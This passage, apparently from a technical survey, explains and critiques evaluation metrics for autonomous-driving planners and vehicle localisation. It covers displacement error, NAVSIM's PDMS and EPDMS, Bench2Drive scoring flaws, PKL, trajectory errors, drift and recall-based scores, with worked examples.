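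They then adapted networks of different sizes to drive along a route and tested them in 30-second simulations in which some other road users reacted to the car. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared planners that differed in design, size and training objective all at once.

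That explanation is plausible, but the study's definition of failure makes the result look stronger than it is. The study counted a scenario as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A network that imitates people better will have fewer progress failures even if it collides just as often. Baniodeh and colleagues also adjusted each network in simulation so that they all drove about equally assertively, which would not have been possible with an open-loop test alone.

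Other work suggests that training on more data improves driving as well as imitation. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured collisions and road departures separately. Both became less frequent as a planner learned from more human driving, though the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study by Naumann and colleagues in which open-loop and closed-loop results improved together as training data increased.

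Even the 2018 experiments roughly show this pattern. Increasing the training data from 12 minutes to 5 hours cut the steering error in the familiar town from 0.0086 to 0.0005, and the success rate rose from 44% to 60%. With 25 hours of data, the error rose slightly, to 0.0007, but the success rate still rose, to 76%.

Within one family of models, too, lower displacement error does not always mean better driving. In the *Lao Siji* experiments, Gao and colleagues trained one version of openpilot for longer on human recordings. It had the lowest displacement error of its group, but among the variants that differed in how much they relied on human recordings, it added the most failures in which the car caused a collision or left the road. Its overall driving score did not change measurably.

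### When an open-loop comparison is informative

An open-loop comparison is most useful when the planners have the same design, inputs and training objective, and differ only in size or amount of training data. If one has a much lower error, it will probably drive better too. The Waymo result supports this use, which could spare developers from simulating every version of a network.

Closeness to the human path predicts good driving much less well when comparing different kinds of planner. On nuPlan, it would have led developers to choose PDM-Open over PDM-Closed, even though PDM-Closed drove far better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant link between L2 error and driving score across seven published planners.

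Average error is also a weak predictor of good driving when the difference in error is small, because smoothing a plan can greatly improve the driving while changing the average error by only 3 cm. Reporting turns separately helps, as does testing from positions slightly off the human's path, although these artificial displacements differ from a planner's own errors.

Even under the best conditions, comparing planners' errors only suggests which planner is better. The Waymo study found that failures become less frequent as error falls, but it did not identify a level of error below which a car is safe. A developer can reasonably use open-loop error to narrow fifty versions to five, but then has to test how those five drive.

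## Scores based on collisions, lanes and progress instead of distance

The distance between a planned path and the human driver's path doesn't show what would happen if a car followed the plan. Testers who know where the road and the other vehicles were can simulate a car following the plan and check whether it hits anything, leaves the road or makes progress. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings.

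### NAVSIM's score, term by term

The planner receives sensor data and ego status from one moment of a recorded drive and outputs a four-second trajectory. A controller then steers a simulated car along it on a map, in steps of a tenth of a second. The planner gets no further input, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the test is still open-loop. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

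PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

Papers usually multiply it by 100. Dauner and colleagues define the five terms in their supplement:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
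| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car, at any step, is within 0.9 seconds of a collision at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of the distance the car could safely have covered, up to 1 |
| Comfort (C) | 1 if acceleration, jerk (how fast acceleration changes) and similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving, otherwise 0 |

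The first two terms multiply the rest of the score, so a single collision with a road user or one corner of the car off the road reduces it to zero. The other three terms only subtract points. For example, a car loses 42 points for following another too closely, and a car that stays parked on a clear road still scores 58.

The test scenes are harder than those in nuScenes. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which a car could score more than 80 by keeping its speed and heading, and scenes in which the human driver scored less than 80. On the remaining test scenes, a planner that received only ego status scored 65.6, while TransFuser, which uses three forward-facing cameras and lidar, scored 84.0. Ego status alone is therefore much less useful here than on nuScenes, where it worked very well.

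### A safe lane change and a clipped kerb

The example car is travelling at 10 metres per second in the middle of its lane, with a kerb along the right edge and an empty lane on the left going in the same direction. The human driver continues straight and covers 40 metres in four seconds. The car could safely have covered 50 metres, so its progress score is 40/50, or 0.8.

One plan keeps the same speed but moves smoothly into the left lane, 3.5 m away. Another drifts slowly to the right and ends 0.9 m from the human's position. The car had only 0.8 m to spare, so its side ends up over the kerb.

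| | Lane change | Clipped kerb |
|---|---|---|
| ADE (m) | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| FDE (m) | 3.50 | 0.90 |
| NC | 1 | 1 |
| DAC | 1 | 0 |
| TTC | 1 | 1 |
| EP | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| PDMS | 92 | 0 |

The plan that hits the kerb scores about four times better on distance. PDMS ranks the two plans correctly, but only because of the drivable-area term. If the drift had ended at 0.6 m, less than 20 cm from the kerb, that plan would also have scored 92. Like the curb collision rate, PDMS shows whether the car touched the edge, but not how close it came.

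The drivable-area check also depends on accurate maps and an accurate box to represent the car. Human drivers failed it 3% of the time before Dauner and colleagues removed any scenes, often because the box was slightly too large. Removing the scenes that humans failed ensures that an acceptable plan exists for each remaining scene, but it probably also removes some of the narrowest places.

### What version 2 adds

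Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM v2, which uses an extended score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

Driving direction compliance (DDC) penalises driving on the wrong side of the road, traffic light compliance (TLC) penalises running a red light, and lane keeping (LK) measures how well the car stays in its lane. Two terms replace the old comfort check. History comfort (HC) takes the car's recent motion into account, and extended comfort (EC) compares successive plans and penalises a planner whose plans keep changing.

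The lane-keeping check still depends on distance. Outside junctions, a plan fails the check if it stays more than 0.5 m from the route's centreline for 20 steps in a row, or two seconds. If the route's centreline stays in the right-hand lane, the safe lane change above fails and scores 81 instead of 94. The plan that clips the kerb passes this check because the car is more than 0.5 m off centre for only the last 1.8 seconds, though the plan still scores zero overall.

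Cao and colleagues also added a filter to avoid penalising justified manoeuvres, such as briefly using the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. If the human driver broke a rule in a scene, the plan gets full marks for that rule, so the score again depends on what one driver did. If the human waited behind a parked van and the planner safely goes round it, the plan can still lose points for driving on the wrong side.

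The filter can also excuse bad driving, because when the human breaks a rule, it forgives every violation of that rule and not just the human's manoeuvre. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, found that it would apply to 12.2% of NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes, mostly because of lane keeping. In 2,156 scenes, the human appears to run a red light, so any plan could do the same without losing points. Many of these violations may be labelling errors. Dauner and colleagues tried a traffic-light check for the first version but left it out because label errors often made human drivers seem to run red lights.

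The developers of the planner GTRS-Dense used the same filter to label its training data. For each scene, the planner learns which of 16,384 possible trajectories are good. In scenes where the filter excused lane keeping, a median of 14,391 trajectories per scene had failed the lane-keeping check, and the filter marked them all as passes. Guo and colleagues briefly retrained the planner on the unfiltered labels. In test scenes where the filter applied, its lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points, but its successive plans became less consistent. Its EPDMS, calculated without the filter, did not clearly change.

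The larger change in version 2 is a second stage that tests whether a planner can recover from a slightly different position. Cao and colleagues generated camera images from positions around the one the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side. The planner makes a new plan from each position. The benchmark averages the scores for these plans, giving more weight to starting positions close to where the planner's first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first-stage score. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and averages 0.6 in the second gets 0.54 overall.

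Published EPDMS scores may not be comparable with each other, because the benchmark's developers corrected the filter after some groups had reported results. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from the earlier code with an asterisk.

### What NAVSIM's checks leave out

In the first version of NAVSIM, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so if the car cuts in front of one, that vehicle may hit it from behind. The benchmark ignores most such collisions because a real driver might have braked, so a planner gains little from detecting vehicles behind it. Dauner and colleagues suspect that this is why a version of TransFuser with only a forward camera view scored 83.8, almost the same as systems that also had a rear view. In version 2, vehicles react according to the Intelligent Driver Model, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

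The collision check also works only for labelled objects. The nuPlan data has no labels for some types of object, so a plan that drives through one can get full marks. An L2 score might penalise that plan for departing from the path of the human driver, who steered round the object. Waymo's raters could see such a hazard in the video, which is one advantage of scores based on human judgement.

Planners now score close to the maximum on several of the terms. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares planners whose comfort scores are all between 99.8 and 100, so comfort no longer helps to rank them. The collision term is still informative, though the percentages make the differences look small. The paper's own planner, also called SafeDrive, scores 99.5 and UniAD scores 97.8, so UniAD fails roughly four times as often. The SafeDrive planner caused 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes.

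Once most plans avoid collisions, progress can decide the ranking. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists the results of DriveRL, a planner that receives the true positions of everything around it:

| | NC | DAC | TTC | Comfort | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveRL | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 91.5 | 95.8 |

DriveRL has a higher PDMS than the human but does worse on every term except progress. The human's safety results are perfect partly because scenes in which the human scored badly were removed. Even so, a system can have a higher PDMS and more collisions, which readers can see only from the separate terms.

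### Weighing an error by its effect on the plan

Testers can also judge a car's perception by how it affects the car's driving. Ordinary object-detection scores penalize a missed car about equally whether it is far away or braking just ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed weighting each detection error by how much it changes the plan.

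They trained a network that takes a map and a list of objects and predicts where the car will be over roughly the next four seconds. For each time step, it gives a probability for every 0.3 m square of ground. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's, then compare the results:

PKL = the sum of p × ln(p / q) over all squares and time steps

Here p is the probability given the true objects and q is the probability given the detected ones. PKL stands for planning KL-divergence, after a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. PKL is zero if the detector's errors don't change the plan.

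Imagine a single time step with only two squares, one where the car has kept going and one where it has stopped. With the true objects, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector reports a vehicle ahead that isn't there, they become 0.1 and 0.9, and

PKL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

If the detector misses a parked car far off to the side, the probabilities stay the same and PKL is zero.

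Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from recorded scenes. PKL rose more when the missing vehicles were closer or faster, while the standard nuScenes detection score hardly changed. They then showed people 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked two sets of errors differently, and asked which set was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% matched the PKL ranking, although some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

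However, a large change to the plan isn't necessarily dangerous. If the detector misses a real vehicle ahead, the probabilities in the example are reversed and PKL is again 1.76. That error may cause a crash, while the one in the example makes the car brake unnecessarily. Faults in the planning network also affect PKL. If the network's plans barely change in response to cyclists, failing to detect one will add little to the detector's PKL.

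### Bench2Drive's driving score

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. It has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. The driving score for a route is

driving score = percentage of the route completed × the penalty factors for all infractions

and the final score is the average over all routes. Kim and colleagues list the factors:

| Infraction | Factor |
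|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting anything else | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to give way | 0.70 |
| Taking over four minutes to get through the situation | 0.70 |

A car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. One that finishes but hits a pedestrian scores 50, and so does one that stops safely halfway and never finishes. Bench2Drive also reports the success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction. Both cars that score 50 fail by that measure, so neither the score nor the success rate distinguishes the car that hit a pedestrian from the one that stopped safely.

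The benchmark leaves out CARLA's penalty for driving too slowly and reports speed relative to other traffic separately, as "efficiency". *SimLingo* (2025) points out that slow driving makes it much easier to react to other road users. A high driving score is therefore less impressive if efficiency is low.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that planners' training data includes the test towns. The results therefore show little about how the planners would drive somewhere new.

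### Who is steering?

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) reported several faults in Bench2Drive's test procedure. One is that the default controller, which turns a planned trajectory into steering, in some conditions ignores the plan and steers towards a point on the assigned route. This was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios it happened in more than half of all frames. It can correct a planner's drift before the errors compound, and so hide the compounding that a closed-loop test is supposed to reveal. It can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

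Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off this behaviour and retested UniAD and VAD on ten routes. They also tested a simple program that ignores all sensor data, drives at 5 metres per second and steers towards the route point.

| | Default controller | Planner's own steering |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| No sensors, constant speed | 48.57 | – |

With the default controller, UniAD and VAD both scored within five points of a program that couldn't detect anything. Ten routes are a small sample, and failing one can lower a score by ten points, but UniAD's 34-point drop is too large to dismiss. Of the eight planners in the wider study, only these two use this controller, so their scores are hard to compare with the others.

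The route point was also too far ahead of the car. In the training data, it was usually about 5 m ahead, but in UniAD's tests the median distance was 65 m. Moving it closer raised UniAD's score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32.

The study's title refers to a fault in Bench2Drive's comfort score. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and counts those in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits. Moving cars usually failed, partly because the code compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates 57 times too large. Stationary cars always pass, and across eight planners the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. The planner VAD, which was stationary 48% of the time, scored highest for comfort.

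Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the code and divided each route by distance instead of time, so that a stopped car gets no points. The correlation fell to 0.06. The old score made planners that drove better seem much less comfortable, but with the new score this trade-off was no longer detectable among planners driving at similar speeds.

### Does NAVSIM's score predict closed-loop driving?

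In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published results to see whether open-loop scores put planners in the same order as Bench2Drive's driving score. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For displacement error, where lower is better, a good result would be close to −1. They report −0.36 for seven planners, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. For PDMS, they report 0.90 for eight planners:

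| Planner | PDMS | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.81 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.02 |

This supports PDMS, but correlations from such small samples are unreliable. The seven pairs of figures printed for displacement error give a correlation of −0.14, not −0.36. Without TCP, the oldest and worst planner in that group, the correlation becomes +0.37, which would mean that planners with larger errors drove better. The figure for PDMS is more reliable, but with eight planners a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

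The two correlations also come from different groups of planners, and the scoring rules differ because the first group's driving scores include penalties for slow driving. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both groups. PDMS ranks these three correctly and displacement error ranks them in reverse order, but a random ranking of three planners would be correct one time in six.

SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It is third on PDMS and has the best results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but is only fifth on driving score. Wang and colleagues think it drives too cautiously, which avoids trouble over four seconds but loses points for slowness and delays over a whole route.

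Their own figures make this doubtful. SafeDrive's progress score on NAVSIM is 84.3, higher than VADv2's 82.3 and Hydra-NeXt's 81.8, yet both of those planners did better on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues say the driving scores in this comparison leave out the penalty for slow driving, but Kim and colleagues list that penalty in their description of the score. If they applied it, SafeDrive was scored more strictly than the others, which could explain part of the reversal. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 with the penalty, slightly below SafeDrive. But the scores Kim and colleagues quote for other planners match those calculated without the penalty, so it isn't clear whether they applied it to SafeDrive.

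A simpler possibility is that the reversal reflects the training and not a weakness in either score. Kim and colleagues trained a separate SafeDrive network for each benchmark, with three cameras and a four-second plan for NAVSIM, and four cameras and a three-second plan for Bench2Drive. The published tables aren't enough to tell whether this explains the reversal, especially as driving scores vary by about five points between runs of the same planner.

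Wang and colleagues also compared the individual terms of PDMS with the driving score. Progress had a correlation of 0.83 and the collision term only 0.45. Multiplying drivable-area compliance by progress gave the same 0.90 as the full formula, without the collision term. The collision term's low correlation doesn't mean that collisions are unimportant, because the driving score rewards finishing the route and most of these planners have similar collision results on NAVSIM. But a score can predict the order of planners on Bench2Drive without measuring much about how often they crash.

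Larger experiments within a single simulator give better evidence. Dauner and colleagues tested 151 planners in nuPlan's simulator, and PDMS followed the closed-loop score more closely than nuPlan's distance-based open-loop score did for all five types of planner. Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners and found that the closed-loop score had a correlation of 0.89 with their two-stage score, 0.83 with a single stage, and almost none with average displacement error.

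Some of this agreement is expected, because PDMS is a reworked version of nuPlan's closed-loop score and checks many of the same things. Most of the planners were also variants of a few designs, and all received the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. Cao and colleagues had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and the comparison of successive plans because nuPlan's simulator doesn't score them, so their result doesn't show that those additions help.

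The evidence is good enough to prefer NAVSIM's score to displacement error for choosing which planners to test further. The score doesn't show how well the chosen planner will drive, though. *LaWanle* found that models that plan NAVSIM's turns well can still fail most turns in closed loop.

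## Position error in three dimensions

Testers grade localisation by comparing each position the system reports with the true position at that moment. If the estimate is off by a metres along the road, b metres across it and c metres in height,

Euclidean position error = √(a² + b² + c²)

Some tests ignore height and measure the error only on the ground.

A drive produces thousands of these errors, so papers summarize them, commonly with the mean or the median. The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the errors are at or below.

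Suppose a system is 0.1 m off in 95 estimates out of 100 and 4 m off in the other five. Its median and 90th percentile errors are both 0.1 m, its mean error is 0.30 m and its RMS error is 0.90 m. A reader given only the median and 90th percentile could not tell that one estimate in twenty was off by more than a lane width.

Something similar happened in a test by Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026), in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*. They compared two ways of locating a car from camera images, using a stock of older images with known positions. The direct method finds the nine most similar old images and calculates the car's position from them. The tracking method also uses the car's recent positions and motion, which helps to rule out places that merely look alike. These are the errors on the ground for three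 drives from 4Seasons, an outdoor driving dataset:

| | Mean (m) | Median (m) | 90th percentile (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.40 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Tracking | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The direct method's median error is 3 cm lower, but its mean error is five times as high. Given its high mean and low 90th percentile, the worst tenth of its estimates must have been off by at least 8 m on average.

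### Forward, sideways or up

Like displacement error, Euclidean error does not depend on direction. An estimate that is 1 m too far left leads the example car to steer 1 m to the right, which puts its side 0.2 m over the line. On a straight road, an estimate that is 1 m too far forward or 1 m too high has the same Euclidean error but leaves the car in the middle of its lane.

Lisus and colleagues report the error in each direction separately for the Boreas Road Trip drives. They tested two systems that match sensor data to a map from an earlier drive, one using lidar and the other radar. On farm roads, the lidar system had an RMS error of 0.41 m along the road and 0.04 m across it, while the radar system's errors were 0.25 m and 0.40 m. The radar system's sideways error was more than ten times as large and would use up half of the example car's margin. Combining the two directions into one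 distance on the ground hides this difference, because the totals are about 0.41 m for lidar and 0.47 m for radar. The radar system also failed on four of the nine drives, meaning its error along or across the road reached 3 m.

In a tunnel, the radar system was off by 0.89 m along the road but only 0.10 m across it. The walls help the system place the car between them, but they look the same for long stretches, so they give little indication of how far the car has gone. The radar system succeeded on six of the eight tunnel drives. The lidar system, which was accurate to a few centimetres on suburban and industrial streets, failed on all eight.

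High speed can produce the same pattern. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) describes a full-size driverless race car whose position estimate, without satellite corrections, was never more than 25 cm off sideways. The lengthways error averaged about 30 cm, with a few peaks near 2 m, all at speeds above 70 metres per second. At that speed the car covers 2 m in 0.03 seconds. But the team had no independent reference system, so these figures are less certain than those from Boreas.

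Snow mainly caused errors in height. Lisus and colleagues built a suburban map on a clear day and used it to locate a car by lidar on clear days and after a snowstorm that left banks along the road. After the storm, the vertical error rose from 3 to 19 cm, while the sideways error rose from 1.4 to 2.5 cm. The three-dimensional error was about four times as large as on clear days, although the estimate of the car's place in its lane had barely changed. With a map made after the storm, the vertical error on snowy days was only 6 cm, so much of the problem came from the mismatch between map and road rather than from the snow itself.

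In the forest, the lidar system's errors were 0.37 m along the road and 0.25 m across it. The reference positions there were uncertain by up to 0.40 m, so it is impossible to tell how much of the error came from the lidar system. Lisus and colleagues left their city route out of the localisation results because its reference was even less consistent. The tunnel result is more reliable because the error of 0.89 m is far larger than the 0.15 m uncertainty in the reference positions there.

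### Errors that disappear when trajectories are aligned

Researchers often move the estimated trajectory to fit the true one before they measure the error. The result is the absolute trajectory error (ATE). Lee and Civera (2022), in *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?*, give the formula. For n true positions gᵢ and estimates eᵢ,

ATE = the smallest value of √[(1/n) × Σ |gᵢ − (R eᵢ + t)|²] over all rotations R and shifts t

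Testers rotate the estimated trajectory to best fit the true one, then move its centre onto the true trajectory's centre. If the system uses a single camera and cannot determine scale, they also stretch or shrink the estimated trajectory.

In *Comparing Trajectories from Positions Alone* (2026), Daum, De Martini and colleagues trace ATE to a 2012 benchmark for systems that build a map as they move. Such a system chooses its own starting point and axes, so testers must align its coordinates with the true ones before comparing them. Alignment is reasonable for judging the shape of a trajectory, but a car that uses an existing map has to know where it is on that map, and alignment removes that information. *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM* (2019) calls the method "inherently problematic" even for map-building systems, because testers calculate the alignment from the estimates they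 are testing.

Suppose every position a car reports is 0.5 m too far east because its map is shifted by that amount. The Euclidean error is 0.5 m throughout, but the absolute trajectory error (ATE) is zero, because it is measured after aligning the two trajectories and a single shift makes them coincide. Alignment also removes rotation, so if the whole estimated trajectory is rotated 1 degree to the left about its starting point, the ATE is still zero, even though the estimate is about 17 m off at a kilometre from the start.

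Neither the Euclidean error nor the ATE shows whether the map offset is dangerous. On a northbound road, if the map's lane lines are also 0.5 m too far east, the two errors cancel and the car stays in the middle of its lane. If the lane lines are in the right place, the car drives 0.5 m off centre, with 0.3 m to spare on one side. The Euclidean error is 0.5 m and the ATE is zero in both cases.

A few very bad estimates can also dominate ATE, as Lee and Civera point out. If two of 100 estimates are 20 m off and the rest are 0.5 m off, the RMS error is 2.87 m, leaving alignment aside. Cutting the error of the other 98 to 0.1 m, a major improvement, lowers the RMS error only to 2.83 m. Lee and Civera's alternative aligns the trajectories by their medians and caps each error. It is more sensitive to the accuracy of ordinary estimates, but it treats every error above the cap as equally bad.

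### Relative error and drift

The relative pose error (RPE) does without a single overall alignment. Testers choose an interval, such as one second or 10 metres, and compare the car's estimated movement over that interval with its true movement. *A Group Theoretic Metric for Robot State Estimation Leveraging Chebyshev Interpolation* (2024) gives the usual definition. If Pᵢ is the estimated pose at step i and Qᵢ the true one, the error over an interval of Δ steps is

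Eᵢ = (Qᵢ⁻¹ Qᵢ₊Δ)⁻¹ (Pᵢ⁻¹ Pᵢ₊Δ)

The first bracket contains the true movement and the second the estimated movement. RPE is the RMS length of the position part of E.

KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012, popularised a version for longer distances. Testers take stretches of 100 m, 200 m and so on up to 800 m, measure the error in the estimated movement at the end of each, and report the average as a percentage of the distance. They report heading drift separately, in degrees per 100 m. These measures suit odometry, which estimates a car's movement step by step without a map.

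To see how the measures differ, suppose the example car drives along a straight kilometre of road and has one of three faults:

| Fault | Mean position error (m) | ATE (m) | RPE over 10 m (m) | KITTI drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is 0.5 m too far left | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Estimates jump 0.5 m left at the halfway point | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07% |
| Estimates overstate distance by 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.20% |

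The first two faults can leave the car with only 0.3 m to spare on one side. The third does not change the car's position in the lane and makes it stop at most 2 m early. Yet the third fault has the largest mean error, ATE and drift.

Drift is also a poor guide to position because it accumulates. A system with 0.2% drift can be 2 m off after a kilometre and 20 m off after ten, unless something else corrects it. The Boreas results show that a system with a good drift score can still fail to find its position on a map. On a highway route called skyway, the lidar system's odometry drifted by an average of 0.77%, and all five drives met the 3% limit that Lisus and colleagues set for a working system. The same system failed on all four drives when it had to locate itself on a map of that road.

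Averages can hide failures here too, because Lisus and colleagues calculate average drift only from the drives that met the limit. The radar system's drift was 0.87% on skyway, where one of five drives met the limit, and 1.25% in the tunnel, where nine of ten did. The lower drift on skyway therefore doesn't show that it was the easier road.

Two other systems used the Doppler effect to measure speed directly, so they depended less on distinctive scenery. Their tunnel drift was about 0.35%, compared with 2.03% for lidar matching. One of them met the limit on all 60 drives, though its developers had worked with an early version of this dataset.

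Outdoors, testers often have only a reference position and no reference heading, and RPE needs both. Daum and colleagues therefore propose a simpler measure, which they call Drift Error:

Drift Error = |1 − estimated distance travelled / true distance travelled|

Drift Error is less sensitive than the usual displacement measure to a common mistake in testing. If the reference receiver and the sensor under test are in different places on a vehicle, they follow different curves in a turn. Daum and colleagues added a false sideways offset of 0.5 m to a walking robot's trajectory over a 5 m arc. The usual displacement measure rose from 0.2% to 37%, while Drift Error rose only to 4.5%. But Drift Error ignores direction, so an estimate that puts a car on the wrong street has zero error if the distance travelled is correct. Drift Error is useful for comparing odometry systems, but it cannot show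 whether a car is in its lane.

ATE and RPE can mislead even as measures of shape. *TACO* (2026), which presents a method for removing false matches from maps, shows two cases in which a trajectory that keeps most of its local structure scores worse on both measures than one so distorted that its true shape is hard to recognise.

### Heading errors

Euclidean position error does not measure heading error. A car that knows its exact position can still misjudge where other objects are. If its heading estimate is off by 2 degrees, it misplaces a point 30 m ahead by 30 × sin 2°, or about 1 m. That is enough to make a vehicle stopped at the edge of the next lane appear to be in the car's own lane.

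Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, measured the effect on networks that learn to draw road maps from camera images. The correct answers in training came from an existing map, cut out around the car's position. Blumberg and colleagues added errors to the position and heading, so that the network learned from misplaced maps, and then tested it on correct ones. Random errors imitated raw satellite positions, and smooth errors imitated a poorly tuned filter. The score is average precision, where higher is better:

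| Error added in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8 |
| Smooth heading error, up to 0.5 degrees | 45.7 |
| Random position error, up to 2 m | 42.1 |
| The same, with heading errors of several degrees | 34.0 |
| Smooth position error, up to 1 m | 37.8 |
| Smooth position error, up to 2 m | 27.0 |

The paper concludes that heading errors matter more than position errors. Its results support this for heading errors of several degrees, but heading errors of a degree or less made almost no difference, and the lowest score came from position errors alone. How position errors change over time also seems to matter. With the same 2 m maximum, smooth errors lowered the score far more than random ones, although the random errors were usually well below the maximum.

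Developers who test map-based systems often leave out heading errors. *D2HDMap* (2026), which presents a network that uses stored map data, notes that many earlier systems were trained without any position errors, and that others were trained with unrealistically small ones and no rotation.

### Old positions

A position estimate takes time to compute, and the car keeps moving. At 30 metres per second, a position reported 0.1 seconds late is 3 metres behind the car. Accuracy tests normally compare an estimate with the car's position when the camera took the image, so an estimate that matches that position has zero error, however late it arrives.

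The distance a car travels while its position is being calculated can be much larger than the position error. In the tests by Quemada-Torres and colleagues, the network that calculates the position took 0.24 seconds per image on workstation graphics cards. At 30 metres per second, a car would travel about 7 m in that time, while the tracking method's median error was 0.17 m. The car can use its wheel sensors to estimate how far it has moved since the image was taken, but the accuracy of its position then depends on those sensors too.

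Timing errors can also distort test results. Daum and colleagues tested a walking robot with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, whose sensors supposedly shared one clock. They found that the estimates from its lidar system were out of step with the reference by about 0.1 seconds (their conclusion says 70 milliseconds). This error raised the system's RPE over 1 m by 65%, from 1.86 to 3.06 cm. When they shifted the estimates by up to 0.4 seconds, some shifts made the lidar system look worse than a simpler one based on leg movements. Few papers report how they matched the clocks, so readers cannot rule out that a timing error reversed the ranking of the systems compared.

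### Counting estimates within a pair of limits

Many benchmarks combine position and heading in a measure called recall, the share of estimates that fall within both of two limits, such as 0.25 m and 2 degrees. An estimate that is 0.2 m and 3 degrees off would not count, because it exceeds the heading limit. Like a miss rate with a single limit, recall does not show the direction of an error or how far it goes beyond the limit.

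Quemada-Torres and colleagues avoid relying on a single pair of limits. They start with a position limit r and a heading limit δ, shrink both together to zero, and average the recall along the way. They call the result AUC, for "area under the curve". It is the same as giving each estimate

1 − max(position error / r, heading error / δ)

with a minimum of zero, and averaging over all estimates.

This measure rewards accuracy more gradually, but it still depends on the starting limits. Outdoors these are 5 m and 10 degrees, and 5 m is wider than a lane. An estimate that is 0.8 m too far to one side, with a perfect heading, scores 0.84. On RobotCar, a dataset of city driving, the direct method scored 0.77 and the tracking method 0.80. A system that always made this 0.8 m error, which puts the example car's side exactly on the lane line, would score higher than both. With the limits that Quemada-Torres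 and colleagues use indoors, 0.5 m and 5 degrees, it would score zero.

The direct method also has a higher AUC on 4Seasons, 0.90 to 0.86, despite its occasional very large errors. Any error above 5 m scores zero, so an estimate that is 50 m off scores the same as one that is 6 m off.

### Accuracy and crashes in a 2022 simulation

In *Benchmarking Visual Localization for Autonomous Navigation*, Suomela, Kalliola and colleagues (2022) tested whether recall predicts how well a car drives when it relies on its own position estimates. They used routes of 1.2 km and about 0.5 km in two towns in the CARLA simulator. They first drove each route in midday sun, taking a picture every 2 m with a camera facing right. The car later found its position by retrieving the five most similar pictures and matching small visual details. They tested eight systems, combining two retrieval methods with four ways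 of describing the details.

The car drove at 4 metres per second and estimated its position from the camera twice a second. A filter combined these estimates with data from simulated wheel sensors, which drifted by 8.5% of the distance travelled. The filter discarded any camera estimate more than 20 m from the car's predicted position.

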